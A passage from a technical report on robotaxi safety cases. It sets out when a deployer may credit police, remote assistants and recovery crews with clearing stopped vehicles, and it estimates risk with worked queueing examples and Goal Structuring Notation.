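The design assumes a fast network with little delay wherever the vehicle goes. Aniculaesei and colleagues point to one covering 280 km of roads in Lower Saxony, but leave connecting the command centre to it for later work.

The controlled-help rule is generally weakest where it relies on the network. A deployer can hire, train and replace an operator, but somebody else owns the mobile network. The accelerator laboratories' standard counts the network as part of the control, so an operator reached over a mobile network is only partly a controlled resource. A second phone contract helps less than it seems to, because the two companies may share masts and cables. The deployer should therefore include connection failures in the operator's failure rate. It should also give the operator no credit for preventing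 harm that would follow within seconds of a lost connection, which is where Brettin and colleagues' argument is strongest.

Koopman accepts that remote staff can be part of a safe system. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he says the question is whether the robotaxi and the remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. But his conditions are demanding. In an earlier article, he recommends that states require remote operators to hold a licence for the type of vehicle, complete defined training, take periodic skill tests and work where the courts have jurisdiction over them. Companies would also have to keep logs of who handled each request.

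The number of staff matters as well as their qualifications. Koopman argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that a company needs a way to bring in more staff quickly when a power cut or an earthquake leaves dozens or hundreds of cars waiting. He also warns against pressure to reduce requests for help, since a car that fails to send one may do something dangerous instead. MITRE recommends that every operations centre have a continuity plan that covers alternate sites, staffing and cyberattacks affecting several facilities.

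Waymo is harder to classify. It says its service does not rely on remote drivers, but that statement covers only steering, and its safety case may still rely on remote advice. Waymo (2025) reports that an outside audit found its safety case programme in line with AVSC guidance and with ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance arguments. This is evidence of an orderly process, but it does not show outsiders whom the safety case credits.

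For the stopped taxi, the deployer would count its remote staff and recovery crew but not the police. To estimate the crew's average time, it needs to include the stops where an officer had already moved the taxi, using the time when the crew arrived or would have arrived. Averaging only the stops that the crew cleared by itself could underestimate that time, because police may step in most often where traffic is worst and the crew would have been slowest.

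The deployer must also not rely on strangers to report a stop that the ADS misses. An alarm that sounds in the operations centre when any taxi has stood in a lane for two minutes would remove that reliance, provided the alarm does not depend on the ADS.

### The measured-help rule

The measured-help rule has precedents, but no one advocates it outright. The closest thing to a theoretical basis is a 2021 workshop paper by Gyllenhammar and colleagues, which Kröger and Brettin summarise. In that paper, whether an MRC is acceptable depends on three quantities: how often vehicles perform MRMs, how risky the resulting position is, and the rate at which stops are resolved. None of these depends on who resolves the stop. An officer who clears the lane after five minutes lowers the risk of a crash there as much as an employee who does so in the same time.

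Suppose the deployer's crew would take 25 minutes on average to clear the taxi. Under the invented figures used earlier, the safety claim fails if the average exceeds 20 minutes. In a third of past stops, a police officer moved the taxi after five minutes. If the deployer credits all of these interventions, the average falls to about 18 minutes and the claim holds. A more cautious deployer might credit the police with clearing the taxi in only a fifth of stops, which raises the average to 21 minutes, so the claim fails.

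So the verdict depends on how cautious the deployer is, and a deployer that wants to launch has an incentive to apply little caution. An obvious alternative is for the deployer to station its crews closer.

A deployer can try to improve help it does not control. Waymo (2024) says that TÜV SÜD independently reviewed its programme for educating emergency responders. If such training works, a larger share of the officers who attend a scene should manage to move the car, and the deployer could measure that share.

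Outside help that has been measured can also hide a decline in the safety of the vehicles themselves. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a "risk subsidy", in which a manufacturer adds automatic emergency braking, which makes a car safer, and then an automation feature that makes it more dangerous. The car still compares well overall with older cars that have no emergency braking, so nobody notices the harm from the automation.

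Police help can make a robotaxi look safer than it is on its own in the same way. If new software strands taxis twice as often while officers learn to clear them twice as fast, the number of injuries may not change. A deployer that uses the measured-help rule should therefore report stops and rescues separately.

### The human-comparison rule

Human drivers also stall in traffic lanes. Police officers push their cars aside, and nobody asks for a safety case. The human-comparison rule uses this help as its baseline.

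The general form of the idea is popular. A German government ethics commission held in 2017 that automated vehicles should cause less harm than human driving, a condition known as positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen say it was the main criterion Waymo and Cruise used when presenting their safety to the public. The rule is only implicit for rescue. Aurora comes close to stating it when it compares its remote specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers today, but it uses the comparison to describe the specialists' job, not to justify relying on the police.

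The baseline is difficult to set. Koopman and Widen note that the fatality rate per mile in Pennsylvania differs about fivefold between the safest and the most dangerous type of road, so a comparison with average driving can make a driverless taxi that keeps to safer streets look safer than it is. Comparisons of stops have the same problem. The fair comparison is with a well-maintained taxi of the same age, on the same streets, with a driver aboard who can put out a warning triangle.

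Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human-driven taxis stall in a lane once in 50,000 trips and need the police in a tenth of those cases, or once in 500,000 trips. The driverless taxis stop in a lane once in 10,000 trips, and the police help in a third of those cases, or once in 30,000 trips. The driverless service therefore uses police help about 17 times as often. Under the human-comparison rule, the deployer could count on the police for one of every 17 rescues and would have to provide the other 16 itself.

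Used this way, the comparison sets a limit on public help. Comparing only total injuries sets no limit, because a service that prevented enough ordinary crashes could leave each stopped taxi in the road for an hour and still have fewer injuries overall.

### Does help have to be guaranteed?

The lack of a guarantee that the police will come is not by itself a reason to leave them out of a safety case. Chemical plants credit a relief valve while assuming that it fails once in a hundred demands. Brakes, cameras and salaried operators fail as well. If every measure needed a guarantee, a safety case could credit nothing, including the ADS.

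One better reason for strictness is that the reliability of the help is usually unknown. A manufacturer can test thousands of valves, but a police force is unlikely to record how often its officers fail to move a robotaxi. This objection justifies giving the police no credit on the first day in a new city, but it weakens as records accumulate, and some credit may be justified after a few years.

Common-cause failure is harder to solve, although it affects employees too. Koopman and Widen list faulty software updates as a possible cause. An update that strands 200 taxis would overwhelm both the police and ten recovery crews.

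Police have one advantage over the company's staff. They have their own radios and vehicles and do not wait for a request from the ADS, so they may still be able to help when the company's network is down. This difference matters because, as Kröger and Brettin recall from the nuclear industry, duplicating a safety system does not make its failure extremely unlikely unless the backups also differ in design. An earthquake would remove the police's advantage, so a deployer has to consider each cause of failure separately.

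The deployer's control over an intervention matters because circumstances change. If its own crew is late, the deployer can hire more people, move the depot or find another contractor. If the police become slower, perhaps because of a budget cut or an order to leave robotaxis alone, the deployer can only reduce or suspend its service. A rate measured last year may no longer hold, and nobody has a duty to warn the deployer.

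The last ground is the burden on the public, and it would apply even if police always came. In a presentation to San Francisco's transport authority, Koopman (2023) urged officials to ask what burdens robotaxis now place on the public, including congestion and blocked emergency responders. An officer who is moving a taxi can't answer another call, and using a cautious figure in the safety case doesn't change that. The deployer could address this objection by paying the city, under contract, to clear taxis within a fixed time. The officers assigned to that work would then become a controlled resource.

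### Risk shifted to other people

Koopman and Widen extend the objection about cost to include physical danger. A robotaxi that stops is less likely to hit somebody, but if it delays a fire engine, it raises the risk to a person elsewhere who gains nothing from the trip. An analysis of total risk might miss this harm, since the total can fall while that person's risk rises.

Koopman and Widen therefore propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints. One constraint may limit total risk, but others would limit the risk to particular groups or forbid certain behaviour. For instance, a robotaxi might have to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk its software calculates. It might also have to avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck.

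Koopman and Widen illustrate the need for separate limits with a hypothetical case in which total road deaths fall by half but pedestrian deaths double. In their paper on net risk, they add that the risk analysis of an in-lane stop should include what happens afterwards, such as another vehicle hitting the car or a delay to the emergency services. They would also prohibit any net transfer of risk onto vulnerable groups. Such transfers are a practical concern because some of the San Francisco fire department's complaints about robotaxis came from around the Tenderloin, a poor district with many emergency calls.

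The best reply starts from the harm done by waiting. In a 2017 RAND Corporation report that Koopman and Widen discuss, Kalra and Groves argued that holding back vehicles until they are nearly perfect would lead to deaths that merely better ones would prevent. The same reasoning can be applied to rescue. Every crash that a robotaxi avoids also spares the emergency services a call, so they may have more time overall even if they sometimes have to move a taxi, and that would help the person waiting for a fire engine too. Human drivers also block fire engines, and Koopman and Widen grant that people make all the same mistakes. They also grant that nobody had definitively linked San Francisco's incidents to an injury.

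This reply works against a ban on shifting any risk, which no vehicle could meet, but it is weaker against a limit on how much risk is shifted. A robotaxi avoids crashes because of how it drives, and it would still avoid them if the deployer's own crew cleared it promptly after a stop. Saving lives is therefore a good reason to run the service, but not a reason for the fire brigade to do the towing. The reply is somewhat stronger if paying for crews would delay or shrink the service, though a deployer that argues this should have to support it with figures.

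### A decision procedure

No single rule suits every intervention, because people outside the vehicle intervene for different purposes. Paramedics who treat a passenger after a crash limit the harm it causes. The purpose can also depend on the situation as well as the task. Towing the taxi restores service if it is in a parking bay, but prevents harm if it is in a traffic lane and nobody has hit it yet.

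For each intervention on its list, the deployer can work through these steps:

1. Ask what would happen if the person never came. If nobody would be hurt, the help only restores service and needs no credit. The safety case must still cover the harm that the helper could do, for instance by moving a car with somebody underneath.
2. If somebody could be hurt within seconds, apply the no-credit rule. The vehicle needs its own way to reach an adequate stop, and the deployer may count only the ordinary reactions of other road users, with evidence.
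3. If the danger builds up over minutes, apply the controlled-help rule. Count the remote staff and the recovery crew, along with the failures of everything they depend on, and leave out the police.
4. If the claim then fails, add crews, avoid the worst streets or make the stops rarer. Count uncontrolled help only if employees cannot do the job, the provider has agreed to do it, records support the rate, and the demand is no greater than human-driven cars would create.
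5. If the harm has already occurred, apply the human-comparison rule. Injury statistics for human-driven cars already reflect the work of ambulances and hospitals, so the deployer may assume the same care after its own crashes. It must allow for anything that slows the care down, such as doors that paramedics cannot open. If the safety claim involves no comparison with human drivers, leave emergency care out, as chemical plants do.
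6. Repeat the exercise for each event that could strand many vehicles or cut off help, and remove everyone whom that event would disable.

For the stopped taxi, the results might look like this:

| Intervention | Job | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The driver behind brakes as the taxi stops | Preventing harm within seconds | Ordinary reactions only |
| A remote assistant suggests a path into a side street | Preventing harm over minutes | Yes, after allowing for link failures and wrong answers |
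| The recovery crew tows the taxi out of the lane | Preventing harm over minutes | Yes, up to the number of stops the crew can handle at once |
| A police officer directs traffic around the taxi | Preventing harm over minutes | None, unless the conditions in step 4 are met |
| Paramedics treat a passenger after a crash | Limiting harm | The same as for a human-driven taxi |
| A technician collects the taxi from a parking bay | Restoring service | None needed |

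The exception in step 4 is likely to matter most on motorways. A recovery crew may be unable to work safely beside fast traffic until somebody closes the lane, and in some places only the police or the road authority are allowed to close it. The deployer's own crew then depends on an organisation the deployer does not control. If that organisation will not agree to a role and a response time, the deployer should keep its taxis off the motorway.

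## Estimating how much risk the help removes

Once a deployer has decided whose help may count, it has to quantify how much risk that help removes. For the taxi stopped in a traffic lane, this means estimating how long taxis block the road with the help and how long they would block it without the help.

### Frequency, danger and waiting time

Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, supplied the three quantities behind the measured-help rule. Multiplying them gives an estimate:

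risk per hour of driving = stops per hour × risk per minute stopped × average minutes until somebody clears the taxi

Kröger and Brettin, who summarise the paper, list the factors without multiplying them, and the product is right only if every minute in the road is equally dangerous. The product also leaves out two risks that arise once per stop, however short the wait. The driver behind may hit the taxi as it brakes, and whoever moves the taxi afterwards may cause a crash. The deployer has to add both risks to the product. Faster help doesn't reduce the risk of being hit while braking, and it may make a crash during the move more likely if the helper hurries.

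Gyllenhammar and colleagues also argue for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, since the stopping places a vehicle can reach depend on its faults. The deployer should therefore calculate the risk for each kind of place and add up the results. In an invented example, half the stops happen on quiet streets, where each minute carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of an injury crash and the crew arrives in 5 minutes. The other half happen on fast roads, where the chance is 1 in 10,000 per minute and the crew takes 25 minutes. Multiplying the average chance per minute by the average wait underestimates the risk by about a third, because the most dangerous stops also last longest.

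### The chance that remote help succeeds

The average wait depends heavily on how often remote staff can clear a stop without sending anyone. All five steps of remote help have to work, from detecting the problem to having the authority to act. If each step works 95% of the time and the failures are independent, all five work together only 77% of the time:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

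The deployer would need about 99% reliability at every step to succeed in 95% of stops. A high figure for one step, such as the share of calls that staff answer promptly, is therefore weak evidence that the whole process is reliable.

Assuming that the steps fail independently is fairly pessimistic here. If the same bad connection causes several steps to fail in one stop, the failures affect fewer stops, and the overall success rate could be as high as 95%. But shared causes of failure between helpers make a backup less useful. Suppose the remote staff and the recovery crew each fail in 23% of stops. If their failures are independent, both fail in about 5% of stops. If the same events cause both to fail, both fail in 23% of stops, and the crew adds nothing as a backup.

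### A worked example

In a hypothetical taxi service, each taxi stops in a lane once per 1,000 hours of driving. In ordinary hours, remote staff clear 95% of these stops in 3 minutes, and the deployer's crew clears the rest in 45 minutes. The average wait is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 45 = 5.1 minutes.

In 0.1% of hours, or about nine hours a year, something like a power cut disrupts the whole city. During those hours, stops are 100 times as frequent. Remote staff clear only 20% of them, still in 3 minutes. The crew takes 240 minutes to clear the others.

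| Per 1,000 hours of driving | Ordinary hours | Disrupted hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 999 | 1 |
| Expected stops | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Average wait | 5.1 minutes | 192.6 minutes |
| Total time stopped | 5.1 minutes | 19.3 minutes |

The total is 24.4 stopped minutes per 1,000 hours. If each stopped minute carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of an injury crash, as in the report's earlier example, there would be about one such crash every 820,000 hours.

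Disruptions cause 9% of the stops but 79% of the time spent in the road. A deployer whose first year included no disruptions would measure 5.1 minutes per 1,000 hours and miss most of the risk.

The removal test gives the size of each credit. Without the remote staff, the crew would have to clear every stop, and the total would rise to 69 minutes. The remote staff therefore remove about 65% of the risk. This probably understates their contribution, because it assumes the crew would be just as quick with 20 times as many ordinary calls.

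Suppose police officers would clear the crew's share of the ordinary stops in 15 minutes, but would have no time for taxis during a disruption. The table compares the effect of crediting the police with the effect of speeding up the crew.

| Variant | Stopped minutes per 1,000 hours | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original service | 24.4 | |
| Original service, police credited | 22.9 | 6% |
| Original service, crew takes 120 minutes in disruptions | 14.8 | 39% |
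| Remote staff clear only half the ordinary stops | 43.2 | |
| The same weaker service, police credited | 28.3 | 35% |

Crediting police help reduces the estimated risk only slightly if the deployer has good remote staff, but a lot if it doesn't. A safety case that needs a large credit for the police is therefore a sign that the deployer's own service is weak. For a deployer with good remote staff, whether to count the police matters much less than how many crews it can send out during a power cut.

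### What the example assumes

The result depends heavily on how common disruptions are, which is hard to estimate. If they took up 0.2% of hours instead of 0.1%, the total would rise from 24.4 to 43.6 minutes. A service that has run in a city for two years may have had one disruption or none, so the estimate has to draw on other evidence, such as the city's history of power cuts, storms and network failures.

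The example also assumes that a minute in a disruption is as dangerous as any other. Jammed traffic moves slowly, so a collision might be less likely to injure anyone. If each disrupted minute were a quarter as dangerous as an ordinary one, disruptions would account for about half of the risk instead of 79%. But a taxi in a jam is more likely to block an ambulance, and dark traffic lights create other dangers.

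The police figures rest on favorable assumptions: an officer comes to every stop the remote staff cannot clear, always moves the taxi and never causes a crash by doing so. The crew's 45 minutes has to run from the moment the taxi stops, including any time the remote staff spend trying to free it. A deployer that counted only from when it dispatched the crew would report a shorter response time for the same service.

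The 240 minutes is also an input, but it should be calculated from the number of taxis waiting and the number of crews. Suppose that in a disrupted hour about 100 taxis in a fleet of 1,000 stop, and 80 of them need a crew. If ten crews each spend 45 minutes per taxi and all the stops happen at once, the last taxi waits six hours and the average wait is a little over 200 minutes, even on clear roads. Twenty crews would bring the average down to about 110 minutes.

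### Staffing as a queueing problem

Remote staff have the same difficulty, and call centres have a standard way of dealing with it. Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, applied the Erlang C formula, which estimates the chance that a caller has to wait. It starts from the load *a*, which is the number of requests per hour divided by the number one operator can handle per hour. For *m* operators:

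chance of waiting = *W* / (*W* + *S*)

Here *W* = (*a*<sup>*m*</sup>/*m*!) × *m*/(*m* − *a*), and *S* is the sum of *a*<sup>*i*</sup>/*i*! for every whole number *i* from 0 to *m* − 1.

Suppose a centre receives 120 requests an hour and each takes 5 minutes on average. One operator can handle 12 an hour, so the load is 10. Ten operators would not be enough, because requests come irregularly and time lost in a quiet spell never comes back. The formula gives these results for larger teams:

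| Operators on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 45% | 2.5 minutes |
| 15 | 10% | 1 minute |
| 20 | 0.4% | 30 seconds |

With 20 operators, half the staff are idle at any moment on average. This spare capacity makes a prompt answer likely, though a manager looking only at costs would see it as waste.

Goodall's target is that a vehicle should need help and find no operator available no more often than a human driver becomes incapacitated at the wheel. Airline pilot records suggested a rate of about 2.3 incapacitations per 10 million hours. If a vehicle asks for help once every 397 hours, no more than about one request in 11,000 may have to wait for an operator. This target is strict for a taxi that has already stopped, but it could be justified for requests made while the vehicle is moving.

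By this method, between 4,074 and 37,538 operators could support all driving in the United States, depending on whether a request takes one minute or ten. In the case Goodall tested, changing the target from one failure in 100 hours to one in a billion required only 6.3% more operators. But that case was a national pool with a load in the thousands, where random peaks largely cancel out. In the small centre above, reducing the share of waiting requests from 45% to 0.4% takes 67% more staff. A staffing ratio from a much larger service is therefore unsuitable for a deployer opening in a new city with its own small team.

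The request rates are the weak point of Goodall's estimate. The 397-hour figure comes from Waymo's 2018 disengagement reports, and Goodall notes that test drivers started some of these disengagements and that the cars may have missed other situations where they needed a person. Current figures are also hard to find because the companies refused to give their intervention rates to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

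Counting everyone on a shift also overstates how many people are at their desks. Goodall assumed 12-hour shifts, and a reviewer of the paper suggested that the work might call for shorter ones with more breaks. Aurora uses 12-hour shifts, day and night, and tells its specialists to leave their workstations during breaks. That is good practice for avoiding fatigue, but the queueing calculation should count only the people who are available to answer.

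### When many requests arrive together

Goodall tested the model against a terrorist attack that puts a million extra vehicles on the road. At the night-time peak, 57% of requests have to wait, but the average wait is only 8 seconds. In the daytime, when more operators are on duty, 16% have to wait and the average wait is under a second.

These results are less reassuring than they look because Goodall assumes that each vehicle still requests help at its usual rate, so the extra vehicles raise the night-time load by only about 6%. In a power cut, the vehicles already on the road would all request help more often. Stanford CIS quotes Waymo as reporting a spike in requests and a backlog during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Koopman, in Fortune (2025), called this an "operational management failure".

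The Erlang C formula doesn't apply once the load exceeds the number of operators, but simple arithmetic is enough. The centre with 20 operators can handle 240 requests an hour. Suppose a power cut raises demand from 120 requests an hour to 720 for one hour. By the end of that hour, 480 vehicles are waiting, and the last in line will wait two hours. Demand then returns to 120 requests an hour, so the backlog shrinks by only 120 an hour and takes four more hours to clear. The average wait over the five hours is one hour. The table above doesn't show these delays, and it makes the same 20 operators look almost perfect.

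Calling in more staff helps a great deal if they come soon. With 20 extra operators at work after the first half-hour, the backlog peaks at 360 and disappears an hour after the surge ends. The total time vehicles spend waiting falls by about two-thirds. A deployer claiming credit for these operators would need to show that they can start within half an hour at any time of day, and that the event that stranded the taxis would not keep the staff away from work.

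The same check applies to a real fleet. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for its 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, 2026). If each request took one minute, they could answer at most 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per vehicle. That may be plenty on a normal evening, but if every vehicle asked for help once every ten minutes, there would be 18,000 requests an hour, more than four times what the assistants could handle.

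Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied queues in which requests arrive in large batches. They had in mind a car that would simulate several ways an uncertain situation ahead might develop and send each to a different operator, so that advice was ready before the car arrived. One car would then create many tasks at once. They point out that disasters also produce large batches, and the mathematics is the same.

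In their model, the number of operators grows in proportion to the size of the batches. The queue rises suddenly when a batch arrives, then drains until the next one. The staffing question is how many operators are needed so that the queue rarely exceeds what they can handle. They concluded that even when requests arrive in batches, remote centres were already far more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car.

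For a taxi fleet, the batch is the number of vehicles that one event can stop. If a city-wide power cut stops one taxi in ten, doubling the fleet doubles the batch. The savings Goodall found in a large pool then disappear, and a deployer that adds taxis has to add emergency capacity at the same rate. The deployer could also reduce the batch, for example by having taxis pull over and wait at the first sign of a power cut.

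The choice of performance measure can hide all this. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) sets the ratio of remote drivers to trucks by limiting either the average delay or the longest queue. In one scenario, 125 remote drivers do the work of 250 truck drivers, partly because trucks stand idle between trips. A limit on average delay is acceptable in haulage, where a late truck mostly just costs money. For taxis stopped in traffic lanes, the safety case should also limit the longest wait for help during a plausible disruption.

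### Data on how remote operators perform

A queueing model estimates when a person will be free, but the probability that they then make an error has to be estimated separately. Nuclear plants and other industries do this with human reliability analysis, which adjusts that probability for conditions such as workload, fatigue and the quality of procedures. *Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) adapts these conditions to remote operators of driverless fleets. Its list covers the organisation, the individual, the situation and the team, and includes network delay, the number of vehicles per operator, task switching, and how well the alarms match the time an operator needs.

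They also apply the conditions to the automated driving system (ADS), treating it as a member of the team. A worn sensor or an overloaded computer is roughly the ADS's equivalent of operator fatigue. This could help analysts notice failures in which the operator and the ADS rely on each other, such as when an operator trusts an ADS that is waiting for the operator's advice.

But the study gives no error probabilities. Correa-Jullian and colleagues say that few projects have collected data on remote supervision and that validating such models is still difficult. A deployer can use their list to judge when a measured success rate may no longer apply. For example, a deployer that measured a 95% success rate with one operator for every ten vehicles would need new evidence before moving to one for every forty.

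Trials of remote driving provide measurements, though of a different task. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) reports on 14 trained remote drivers who covered 24,221.5 km on public roads in Las Vegas. Abrupt braking, acceleration and steering became less frequent over roughly the first 600 km of experience. Average speed levelled off after about 400 km, at 21 to 25 km/h. The drivers worked only in daylight and dry weather, on streets with limits up to 35 mph. The small sample left wide margins of error. Hans and Walter work for Vay, whose service they studied.

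The study also compared two kinds of training. Drivers who had learned the area road by road braked less often than drivers trained on typical scenarios, and their harsh braking was slightly gentler. But drivers with more than 500 km of experience covered 77% of the first group's distance and only 9% of the second's. Hans and colleagues acknowledge that experience may explain part of the difference in braking, but it could well explain most of it.

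For the stopped taxi, the learning curve is the more useful result. If a remote driver moves each stranded taxi 300 metres, the driver would need 2,000 rescues to reach 600 km. A deployer that employs remote drivers only for rescues therefore can't expect them to improve much on the job, so they have to practise in training drives. The trial does not show how often a driver would succeed when suddenly connected to a damaged car in the middle of a junction.

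That leaves the deployer's own records and exercises, which should be interpreted cautiously while the numbers are small. If remote staff cleared 57 of the first 60 stops, their observed success rate is 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 88% (the lower limit at 95% confidence). In the worked example, using 88% would raise the average wait in ordinary hours from 5.1 to 8 minutes. Evidence about disruptions is even more limited. A power cut that strands 300 taxis provides 300 response times but only one example of a power cut, and the next may happen at night or disable the mobile network too.

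### Supervisors and rare failures

Another difficulty is that human reliability may change as the vehicles improve. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, examined test vehicles with a supervisor who has to notice when the automation goes wrong. They include this product in the rate of failures that reach the road:

unmitigated failures per hour = automation failures per hour × share that the supervisor fails to correct

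Koopman and Osyk argue that the share of failures a supervisor catches can fall as the automation improves, so better automation may not make testing safer. A supervisor who has to correct the vehicle every few minutes stays alert, but one who has seen nothing go wrong for weeks may lose concentration and respond late or wrongly when something does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the automation fails once in 100 hours and the supervisor misses one failure in 100. One failure goes uncorrected every 10,000 hours. A better version fails once in 1,000 hours, but the supervisor now misses one failure in five, so one goes uncorrected every 5,000 hours. The combination is half as safe even though the automation is ten times as reliable. If the automation fails only once in 100,000 hours, one failure goes uncorrected every 200,000 hours, even if the supervisor misses half of them. The dangerous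 period is in between, when failures are too rare to keep the supervisor alert but still common enough to hurt people.

Koopman and Osyk therefore want a safety case for testing to show that the supervisor is alert and responds in time, that the response works, and that the pattern of failures suits human supervision. The numbers above only illustrate their argument about how to build such a case, and the size of the effect would have to be measured.

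Later work supports the same conclusion but doesn't establish the size of the effect. Koopman has since warned that complacency slows the reactions of remote safety drivers after long inactivity, on top of their problems with delay and unreliable connections. Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, reviewed research on remote operation and found poorer awareness of the situation, heavier workload and less capacity to intervene in time. They criticise plans for one person to supervise more than 30 vehicles. These findings make it harder to assume that a remote supervisor performs like one in the car, but they concern remote work in general and don't isolate a decline caused by rare failures.

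The argument applies less directly to remote assistants, who wait for a request and don't have to spot the problem themselves. They also serve many vehicles, so an assistant who covers 40 taxis may answer requests all day even if each taxi seldom sends one. Kröger and Brettin still expect more errors when a quiet period ends in a sudden, demanding task, but they think experience may make errors less common.

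Assistants get little experience with rare events. They may answer thousands of questions about blocked lanes and almost none about a person trapped under a car. As the ADS learns to handle the easy cases alone, the remaining requests become fewer and harder. The deployer should therefore estimate how often assistants succeed at each type of request separately, and use drills for the types too rare to measure in service.

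This affects the formula at the start of the section, because its factors are not independent. A software update that halves the number of stops won't halve the risk if it removes mostly the stops that remote staff used to clear in 3 minutes, because the average wait will rise. In the worked example, suppose an update prevents half of the ordinary stops, all of them easy ones. The average wait rises from 5.1 to about 7.2 minutes, so the ordinary risk falls by only 29%. It falls by less if the remote staff also become slower through lack of practice.

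## Writing the dependency into the safety argument

A reviewer needs to know whose help produced a figure such as "crews clear stopped taxis in 15 minutes" to judge it. The deployer therefore has to explain in the safety argument which people it relies on, what they must do, and why they can be expected to do it.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Many safety cases set out their argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The reference text is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), which volunteers at the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, maintain. The main elements are:

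| Element | Job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | States a claim | A crew clears any stopped taxi within fifteen minutes |
| Strategy | Explains how a claim splits into smaller ones | Argue separately for ordinary days and power cuts |
| Solution | Points to evidence | Call-out records for the past year |
| Context | Fixes the setting or the meaning of a term | A map of the service area |
| Assumption | States what the argument takes as true | The fire service will respond |

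In Goal Structuring Notation, goals, strategies and solutions support the claim above them, so a reader can follow any claim down to its evidence. Context and assumptions sit beside a claim, with nothing underneath. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* also describes claim trees, which are a simpler version of the notation. The argument can also be written as indented text.

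### "The fire service will respond"

Suppose a deployer writes this sentence as an assumption beside the claim that stopped taxis do not block the road for long. For the assumption to hold, somebody has to call the fire service, the dispatcher has to give the call priority, an engine has to be free and able to get through, and its crew has to know how to move the taxi. Each of these conditions would need evidence if the deployer had written it as a goal, but combining them into one assumption makes the diagram look finished without any.

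A related notation from OMG, a software standards body, has one symbol for an "assumed" claim, which the writer declares without support, and another for a claim that still needs evidence or argument. A deployer that has not yet spoken to the fire service should use the second.

An assumption is harmless when another part of the argument proves it. In *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025) assume in one branch that the ADS has a correct and reliable model of its situation. Two other goals in the same diagram cover the model's reliability and its validity throughout the ODD. Deployers seldom support an assumption about the fire service this way, because they make the assumption to avoid writing that part of the argument.

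The removal test settles whether the assumption may stay. If the safety claim fails without it, the deployer owes the reader an argument.

### Three ways to treat a dependency

A deployer can write a dependency as a claim supported by evidence, as a condition that another party has accepted, or as an assumption with a stated consequence if it proves false. Here is how each might look for a towing firm that serves a ring road:

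| Treatment | Wording | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Claim with evidence | "The firm clears taxis from the ring road within 30 minutes in 95% of calls." | Call-out records and drills |
| Accepted condition | "The firm has undertaken to clear taxis from the ring road within 30 minutes." | A signed contract, and evidence that the firm can keep it |
| Assumption with a consequence | "The firm stays in business. If it closes, taxis leave the ring road the same day." | A way to notice the closure, and proof that the deployer can withdraw the taxis |

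The first treatment suits the deployer's own staff, whose performance it can measure and change.

The second suits a separate organisation that does part of the work. It needs evidence that the firm has enough trucks as well as a signed agreement, because the signature proves only that the firm has a duty. The other party must also have accepted the condition, because a line in the deployer's operating manual telling police to move stopped taxis does not oblige them to do so.

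The third treatment, an assumption with a stated consequence, suits facts that the deployer can neither prove in advance nor get anyone to promise. Stating the consequence lets a reviewer see how much depends on the assumption. If the safety claim would no longer hold when the assumption fails, and the deployer has no other plan, the deployer needs one of the other two treatments. If the plan is to withdraw the taxis, the deployer also needs an indicator that reveals the failure early enough to do so.

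MISRA, a consortium that publishes guidelines for vehicle software, is pessimistic about the second treatment in its *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024). It points out that no single organisation checks whether all the parts of road transport work together to prevent harm. Each organisation deals with its own concerns and makes assumptions about the others. MISRA thinks service contracts between them are probably impractical, because the parties would see too little value in the extra work. It would like each organisation at least to document its important assumptions, but expects commercial secrecy to prevent even that.

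This pessimism seems right for a whole road network, where dozens of organizations would have to agree. It is less convincing for one taxi company and one towing firm, since the towing firm gets paid for its promise. The fire service is closer to MISRA's case because it gains little from promising anything.

### What an agreement proves

An agreement with an outside body is good evidence if it is specific enough for a reviewer to tell whether the body has broken it. Someone with authority over the crews has to sign it. It should state what the crews will do, where and at what hours, how quickly they will do it, and from what point that time is measured. It should also state how many taxis they will handle at once and how much notice the body will give before withdrawing.

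The most informative clause in the agreement covers what happens when the outside body is busy. A fire service may reasonably agree to help only "when resources permit", but the deployer then has no response time to assume for a storm or a power cut, when many taxis may be waiting. Such an agreement supports at most some credit on quiet days, and the deployer still needs records or drills to show how much.

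Other documents prove less than they appear to:

- A training certificate proves that an officer attended a course. It does not show that the dispatcher will send that officer, or that the officer will remember the procedure a year later.
- A telephone number proves that the deployer knows whom to ring. The person who answers may have nobody to send.
- Minutes of a meeting prove that the deployer explained its service. The fire service may have attended in order to object.

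Training does not prove consent either, since San Francisco objected to rescuing Waymos despite the company's training.

### Operation outside the ODD in the SACE method

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a University of York method with ready-made argument patterns in GSN. The argument's top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The pattern divides this claim into safety inside the defined operating conditions and safety outside them, for instance when a flash flood covers the road.

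The claim about safety outside the ODD has three parts:

- The system is aware when it is leaving the ODD.
- It follows a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe while it is outside.
- It stays safe as it crosses the boundary in either direction.

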